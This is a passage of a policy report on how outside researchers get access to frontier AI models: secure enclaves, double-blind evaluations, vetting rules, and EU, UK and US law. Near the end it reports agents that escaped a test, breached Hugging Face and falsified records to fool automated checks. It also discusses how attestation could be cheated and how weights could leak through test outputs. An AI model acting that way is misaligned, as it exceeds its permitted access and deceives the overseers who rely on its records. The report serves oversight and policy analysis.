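Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. The comparison isn't perfect, since a large accounting firm could pay far more in damages for a leak than a small nonprofit could. Still, it suggests that confidentiality is a reason to set conditions on access, but seldom to refuse it to everyone.

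The cost of supporting researchers is a good reason to limit access that engineers must build or supervise, but a poor reason to refuse documents that already exist or queries that researchers pay for. Others have also paid some of the development cost. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended $10,943,400 over two years for software that lets outsiders evaluate models securely, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

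### Bringing the code to the model

Structured access protects weights by reversing the usual arrangement. The researcher sends code to the model, and the model stays where it is. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, using its PySyft software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a process with these steps:

1. Each side publishes a mock version of its secret material, with the same format but invented contents.
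2. The researcher writes a test and tries it out on the mock versions.
3. The researcher submits the code, with rules for what it may use, how it may run and what it may output.
4. Both organizations review the code and approve it.
5. The code runs on the real model and the real test questions.
6. Only the approved results go to the researcher, and the system deletes everything else.

The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret questions. Preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time. Real secrets would have required much more discussion.

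Limiting the size of a test's results makes it very hard to steal a model's weights through them. Suppose each test returns 1,000 scores of 4 bytes each, or 4,000 bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes, so a thief who hid pieces of it in the scores would need 35 million approved tests. Small secrets are harder to protect this way because a page of confidential instructions would fit in the results of one test, so someone also has to check what the code returns.

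The main disadvantage is slowness. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often look at one result before deciding what to measure next. If each of 20 attempts needed a 28-minute approval, the approvals alone would take more than nine hours. A company could avoid this by approving a set of permitted operations once and letting the researcher combine them freely.

Structured access also works for data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers used OpenMined's tools to study viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion, and mentions similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

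### Keeping secrets from both sides

If the code runs on the company's ordinary machines, the company can read the researcher's test questions, and the questions might end up in the next model's training data. A secure enclave can prevent this. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. In a check called attestation, each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to, and sends its secrets only if they match.

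Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a company's closed model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

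*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, openly describes what the testers still had to take on trust. AVERI knew of these limits and accepted them. An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Some of the code that ran the model also stayed hidden, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much engineering.

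So the pilot protects the questions well against an accidental leak, but less well against a company determined to cheat. An independent cloud provider would help, but it would still have to protect the machines from physical tampering, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

The pilot also used a small model that ran on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues leave secure clusters to future work. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, so the method will probably stay rare until companies and evaluators can reuse the same contracts and software. Speed is a lesser obstacle, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

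### Proving which model answered

Secure hardware could also help expose a company that swaps its model or its answers. An enclave can sign a record that links a fingerprint of the model to a particular question and answer. If the company's public product also produced these records, customers could check that it was running the model that passed the test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that signs records of this kind for safety tests. The signature proves what ran but not that the test was good, so a company could obtain a valid record for an easy test.

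Zero-knowledge proofs would serve the same purpose using mathematics instead of trusted chips, letting the company prove that a specific model produced an answer without revealing anything else about the model. But *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes such proofs as prohibitive and secure hardware as more efficient.

| Safeguard | What it protects | How far it has got |
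|---|---|---|
| On-site rooms and company computers | Documents, transcripts and other trade secrets | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Tiered vetting | Models with fewer safeguards | In use for cybersecurity at OpenAI, and for cybersecurity and biology at Anthropic |
| Company runs the researcher's analysis | Users' conversations | Anthropic pilot with three groups |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions | Pilot with one small Gemini model; NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations |
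| Signed record of which model answered | Evaluators and customers, against a swapped model | Research prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The same, without trusted hardware | Proposal for large models |

### RUSI's framework

Companies need a way to decide which safeguards a given request requires. Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, to help with this. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, evaluators, security specialists and policy researchers. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not regulators.

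The RUSI paper's first recommendation is that everyone use the same terms, but it borrows the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues and gives them different meanings. RUSI's AL1 is little more than an ordinary account with basic documentation, while the original AL1 includes versions without safety training and access before release. RUSI's AL3 includes the full weights and training data, while the original includes only a detailed breakdown of the data. A company could therefore announce "AL1 access" and give evaluators much less than Charnock and colleagues intended.

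The central matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. It rates queries and test results lowest overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long make every kind of access riskier.

| Risk | Some of the controls that RUSI suggests |
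|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves, logs of each session, a duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Reconstruction of how the company built it | An interface limited to the agreed test, and a ban on collecting answers to train a copy |
| Harmful use of what a tester learns | Vetting, a deadline in hours for reporting dangerous abilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental leaks | Security training, and a duty to report incidents |
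| Access that outlasts the project | Passwords and keys that expire automatically |

These are sensible measures, and most are standard in other kinds of security work. The ratings are less useful for deciding whether to grant access at all. They are expert judgments of severity, some of the threats are hypothetical, and the ratings aren't weighed against the harm from undetected faults. The matrix also rates queries as a high risk for jailbreaks, although any customer can try one. A company could cite the matrix to refuse almost any request, but that would go against the first recommendation in RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the web page that presents the paper: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation".

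### An evaluator's own rules

Evaluators can make access safer by taking their own precautions. As of February 2026, METR's rules require staff to call unreleased models by random animal code names, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. The researchers on each evaluation also keep a private copy of the analysis code.

Many of the rules deal with ordinary carelessness. METR warns staff about calendar entries on the screens outside meeting rooms, thin walls, and bets on public forecasting sites. Even confirming that METR doesn't have a model can let people work out the rest by elimination. New employees practice answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

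METR staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping judgments outside official statements. This rule protects secrets, but it also means that a researcher who has seen that one company is far more careless than another can't casually say so, and the public has to wait for an official report, which the company may redact.

A small university group could copy the cheaper parts of this system, such as code names, separate folders and a log of mistakes. It would struggle to provide approved devices, constant monitoring and yearly security audits. A secure facility shared by several universities would be more realistic than a separate one for each department.

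### When the test itself is hazardous

Safeguards against theft don't fully address hazardous information, because a test's results may themselves be dangerous. A tester who removes a model's filters and asks for help with a virus may receive instructions that would help anyone who read them. The risk comes from fine-tuning, uncensored transcripts, some training data and model versions without safeguards. Studies of bias, accuracy, privacy or replies to people in distress can mostly go ahead without these.

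There is clear evidence that people misuse models for hacking. Hurel and colleagues cite a criminal who used Claude to help break into networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations. They give no comparable case for biology. The criminal used Anthropic's product and had no special research access.

Limits meant to prevent misuse can also block defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the attack commands. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. An attacker could have done the same, so in this case the filters hindered the defenders without keeping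 much from attackers.

Cryptographers may soon face the same problem. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were speeding up safeguards to stop people using their public and internal models to attack the cryptography that protects the internet, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). The caution is reasonable because the companies had found weaknesses in testing, but cryptographers who want to test whether a model can break a system have to ask it to try.

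Developers can vet testers and give some of them access to a model they otherwise withhold. According to CEPA, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. But everyone else outside the United States had to rely on that one team.

This problem is hardest with biological data. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes keeping most biological data open while restricting the small share that would most help an AI model learn to make a pathogen more dangerous. Such data include measurements of how mutations help a virus spread or evade immunity. Developers can leave these data out of a model's training, but if the data are public, anyone with an open-weight model can train it on them.

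The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It got better at predicting the sequences of other human-infecting viruses and gained a slight ability to recognize coronavirus variants that evade immunity, with an AUROC of 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5.

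Leaving the data out of training gave only partial protection, which supports restricting access to them. But the researchers could run the experiment only because they had the data. Under a strict restriction, anyone who wanted to repeat it on a newer model would need approval. If reviewers approved vaccine developers but turned away testers, the restriction would reduce misuse but make it harder to find out how well the safeguards work.

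Structured access is a promising answer. A tester could submit fine-tuning code to a secure facility that holds both the data and the model, and receive only scores. The virus data and the newly dangerous model would never leave. Limiting the size of the results would not be enough to prevent leaks, though. A flu virus genome has about 13,500 letters, which fit into 3,400 bytes, so a 4,000-byte result could contain the whole genome even though it is far too small to leak a model's weights. A biologist would have to check the results, and the facility would need to approve testers under published criteria and within a fixed time.

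## Where do researchers have a legal right to access?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, guarantees researchers published criteria and a fixed deadline for decisions on their requests for a company's private data, even when the company would rather refuse. Most AI laws guarantee researchers much less, even when they make companies disclose a great deal.

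Researchers have a right of access only if they can obtain a company's data themselves and use it to answer questions that neither the company nor a regulator thought to ask. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot replies badly to suicidal users. A law could require the company to publish the rate, but the company would calculate it by its own standards. If a law instead let a regulator inspect the conversations, the regulator could check the company's figure, but the researcher would learn only what the regulator published.

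| Law | What companies must publish | What a regulator receives or can demand | What researchers can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Reports on their operations and an archive of advertisements | Any data needed to check compliance, and explanations of algorithms | Public data, and private data after vetting |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and in some cases summaries of safety documents | Documents, incident reports and access to the model | Nothing under the Act itself; companies that sign the code promise access to some outside evaluators |
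| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of internal use | Nothing beyond what companies publish |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports | Nothing beyond what companies publish |

### How Article 40 works

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40, whose text is in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives researchers two separate rights against these services. Since 2023, they have been able to request data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Since late October 2025, they have also been able to request private data, by a much more demanding route:

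1. A researcher at a university or other research organization applies through an online portal. A study of several services needs a separate application for each.
2. The application goes to the regulator in the country where the service has its EU base, which is usually Ireland. Researchers can also apply through their own national regulator, which gives an opinion and forwards the application.
3. The deciding regulator checks that the applicants are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, can keep the data secure, need everything they ask for, and will publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures a company takes against them.
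4. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a formal request for the data or tells the researcher why it can't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
5. The company has 15 days to object. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.
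6. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part.

Researchers who pass this process are called vetted researchers. They don't have to live in the EU, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). A company has five working days to ask for mediation, the two sides have 20 to start it, and it can last up to 40. With the 80 working days for the first decision and the two 15-day periods included, a contested request can take about 33 weeks even if nobody misses a deadline. Either side can also go to court.

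In return, researchers can ask for data that no voluntary program in this field has offered to strangers. The Commission's examples include records of what individual users saw and did, results of experiments on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Companies must publish catalogs of the data they hold. Researchers can also request data that the catalogs leave out, which matters because the catalogs so far are, according to Weller, underdeveloped and highly superficial.

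The rules also address several problems researchers have with company programs. A company can't refuse access simply because the data are commercially valuable, though its interests may justify stricter conditions. It has to explain what the data mean, and can't restrict which software researchers use to analyze them. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure research environment, which must have enough computing power for the project.

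### What researchers have obtained so far

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. Some concerned AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). On September 16, almost eleven months after the route opened, Weller said regulators had still not approved any application.

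One account conflicts with Weller's but is probably wrong. On September 4, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. But AlgorithmWatch itself announced only that it was requesting the data.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own failed application. On the day the portal opened, they and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a trial of the procedure. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on February 19, 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. Goanta and Iamnitchi report that they did not prove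 they worked at a university, because their documents were in the wrong language. The regulator's guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, states that the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they wrote the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is sensible advice for a large university, but needing all this support prevents many small groups from using the right. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants should do better.

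The right to public data has a longer record, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025, it fined the social media company X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision, which US lawmakers published in January. For five months after the right took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. Rejected researchers could buy similar access for $5,000 a month.

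The Commission also settled several questions in researchers' favor. A service can't refuse people access to public data for lacking a university post or living outside the EU, and charging them for it can break the law. Its terms also can't forbid qualified researchers to collect public data automatically. X cited that kind of clause when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Access still depends heavily on the company. Snurblog reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters.

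A researcher may not be able to sue a company that ignores Article 40, and may have to ask a regulator to enforce it. The Commission can fine a service up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the courts have not decided whether private individuals can enforce the DSA, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

### ChatGPT comes under the rules

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules and that OpenAI had four months to comply. Researchers can therefore use Article 40 to request data from OpenAI from January 2027. The Commission's list included no other chatbot in mid-October, when Peers last updated his summary, so researchers have no such right to data about Claude.

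It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. But people often use the chatbot without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but not private messages. However, the DSA requires a service to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one.

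This question could decide whether anyone can use Article 40 to study ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users. The subject should qualify, because the DSA lists serious harm to mental well-being among the systemic risks. But a researcher would have to persuade the regulator that an ordinary conversation, with no web search, belongs to a search engine or a related system. OpenAI could then object that access would reveal confidential information, and the regulator would have to decide whether a secure environment would protect that information well enough. A request for the results of OpenAI's experiments on its safety updates might succeed more easily, since nobody would need to read conversations.

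The right to public data is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes each reply for one person, whereas anyone can see a post on X. If the Commission decided that replies available to any visitor were public, researchers could argue that OpenAI must let them send and record test questions automatically, which its consumer terms forbid. Nobody has tested that argument yet.

### The AI Act and outside evaluators

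The EU's AI Act gives researchers no right of access like the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they can do the testing themselves. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office the power to inspect models. If a company's documents don't answer a question, the office can evaluate the model through an API or with the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do this. An academic appointed as an expert could get very deep access, but only to answer the Commission's questions.

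The code of practice goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must have qualified outsiders assess these models. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

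A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The first exemption makes sense for minor updates. The second is harder to police because good evaluators are scarce and busy, so a company that starts looking shortly before a launch could truthfully report that none were available.

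The company also chooses its evaluators, so the code doesn't give a university team the right to be one.

The code comes closest to a right for independent testers in its rules on monitoring a model after release. Companies that sign it promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for choosing them. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and report flaws properly, which is a limited version of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Testers turned down by one of these companies can ask to see its criteria, and if there are none, they have good grounds for a complaint to the AI Office.

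In most cases, only the company and the regulator see incident reports. Under the code, companies must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days if critical infrastructure is affected, and keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. But they publish only high-level summaries of their safety documents, and only when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Researchers can't get the reports through this system to compare incidents across companies.

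The duties on companies began in August 2025, but the Commission said that for the first year it would not treat a signatory's incomplete compliance as a broken promise. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that haven't signed the code (Meta declined to in 2025) must show in some other way that they comply.

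### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 lets companies decide whether to use outside testers. A company's framework has to describe its approach to using third parties, and each report has to disclose how far they were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. If a company invites evaluators, the law doesn't regulate what they see, how long they have or whether they can publish. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If the legislature funds it, CalCompute could help academics run open-weight models,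 but it would not give them access to closed ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't give researchers a right to test models either. It is similar to California's law, but companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

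A reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in four parts. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger this duty.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
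| A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | No harm on this scale is known |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but no injuries are known |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

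So a developer may not have to tell the state that hundreds of agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, because nobody was hurt. Goyal and colleagues read the definition as leaving out what models do during evaluations. The last part of the definition arguably covers some of that behavior, because OpenAI's test measured hacking and was not designed to bring out deception, and METR's investigators found that agents had falsified records to fool automated checks. Even so, the deception would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it did.

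The EU code has a wider definition. Under the code, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days, even if no one is injured. A regulator there would be more likely to hear about a similar breach, although it's less clear how the code applies to a model the company never released, like the one behind most of the attack.

Even when a company files a report in California, researchers can't read it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary with anonymous, combined information. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a company in Hugging Face's position could at least have told the state what it saw.

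### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have models evaluated.

The proposals differ in how closely the government would be involved with the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator access to models through these evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require the government's approval before the release of an advanced model, so the regulator could presumably insist on seeing the evidence first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could not simply ask them to leave.

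All three would give the government access. Transformer describes no right for a university or nonprofit to obtain data or test a model on its own initiative. Outsiders could still benefit if the regulator published its results or hired them as contractors. But a new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Britain's voluntary system

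No British law entitles researchers, or even the government's AI Security Institute, to test a frontier model. The institute therefore has no legal remedy if a company or the US government delays its access.

Social media researchers in Britain have a similar problem. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work, a question that also applies to chatbots. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a right of access for online safety research, but the right won't exist until they make the regulations. In the meantime, British users, like those in the EU, can request their own data from a chatbot company and donate it to a study.

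### The case against mandatory access

Companies object that a legal right to access would be expensive because engineers would have to find data, remove personal details and build secure systems for people the company did not choose. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could strain a company's staff. They suggest having one employee coordinate each evaluation and using common standards so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail each time. Small firms also avoid most of the burden under these laws. The DSA's data rules apply to about 25 services, and there had been 49 applications by May, or roughly two per service. That is a light load, though one request for years of records could take far more work than dozens of small ones.

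Charnock and colleagues also warn of leaks. Evaluators who examine a company's filters may learn how to get around them, and people who test models for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The controls they propose are much like those RUSI suggests. Under Article 40, a regulator can impose such conditions and can end the access of a researcher who no longer meets the criteria. These controls could plausibly work, but the private-data route has hardly tested them, because no researcher had received any data by September.

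Ensuring the quality of evaluators is harder. A poor evaluator can miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm, and a legal requirement will attract firms that are willing to approve anything. The code requires evaluators to have technical expertise but lets companies choose them. Article 40 does not let the company choose, but its conditions cover applicants' independence, security and purpose, not their research ability. Regulators could ask independent experts for an opinion on that ability, as the rules already allow them to do on other points.

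A law can also guarantee the wrong kind of access. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, seeing inside the model (white-box access) hardly helped to measure unfair treatment, so a statute that guaranteed it to everyone would do little for someone auditing a hiring tool. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that can't open up its model could offer the auditor more data or computing power instead. To allow such trades, the law would have to let a regulator decide case by case rather than fix a list of required access in the statute.

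The DSA's record so far also supports the skeptics on speed. The three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot got their results while DSA applicants were still waiting. But Anthropic chose those groups, and a legal right matters most to researchers whom a company would turn away. X accepted fewer than one in twenty applicants in May 2024, and it was fined €40 million for this only because a law required it to provide access.

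Much of the delay under Article 40 comes from vetting researchers rather than from the companies. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that the regulators are short of resources and that most of the work falls on Ireland. More staff in Ireland would help, and so would standard documents on employment and data security that a university could prepare once and reuse for every application.
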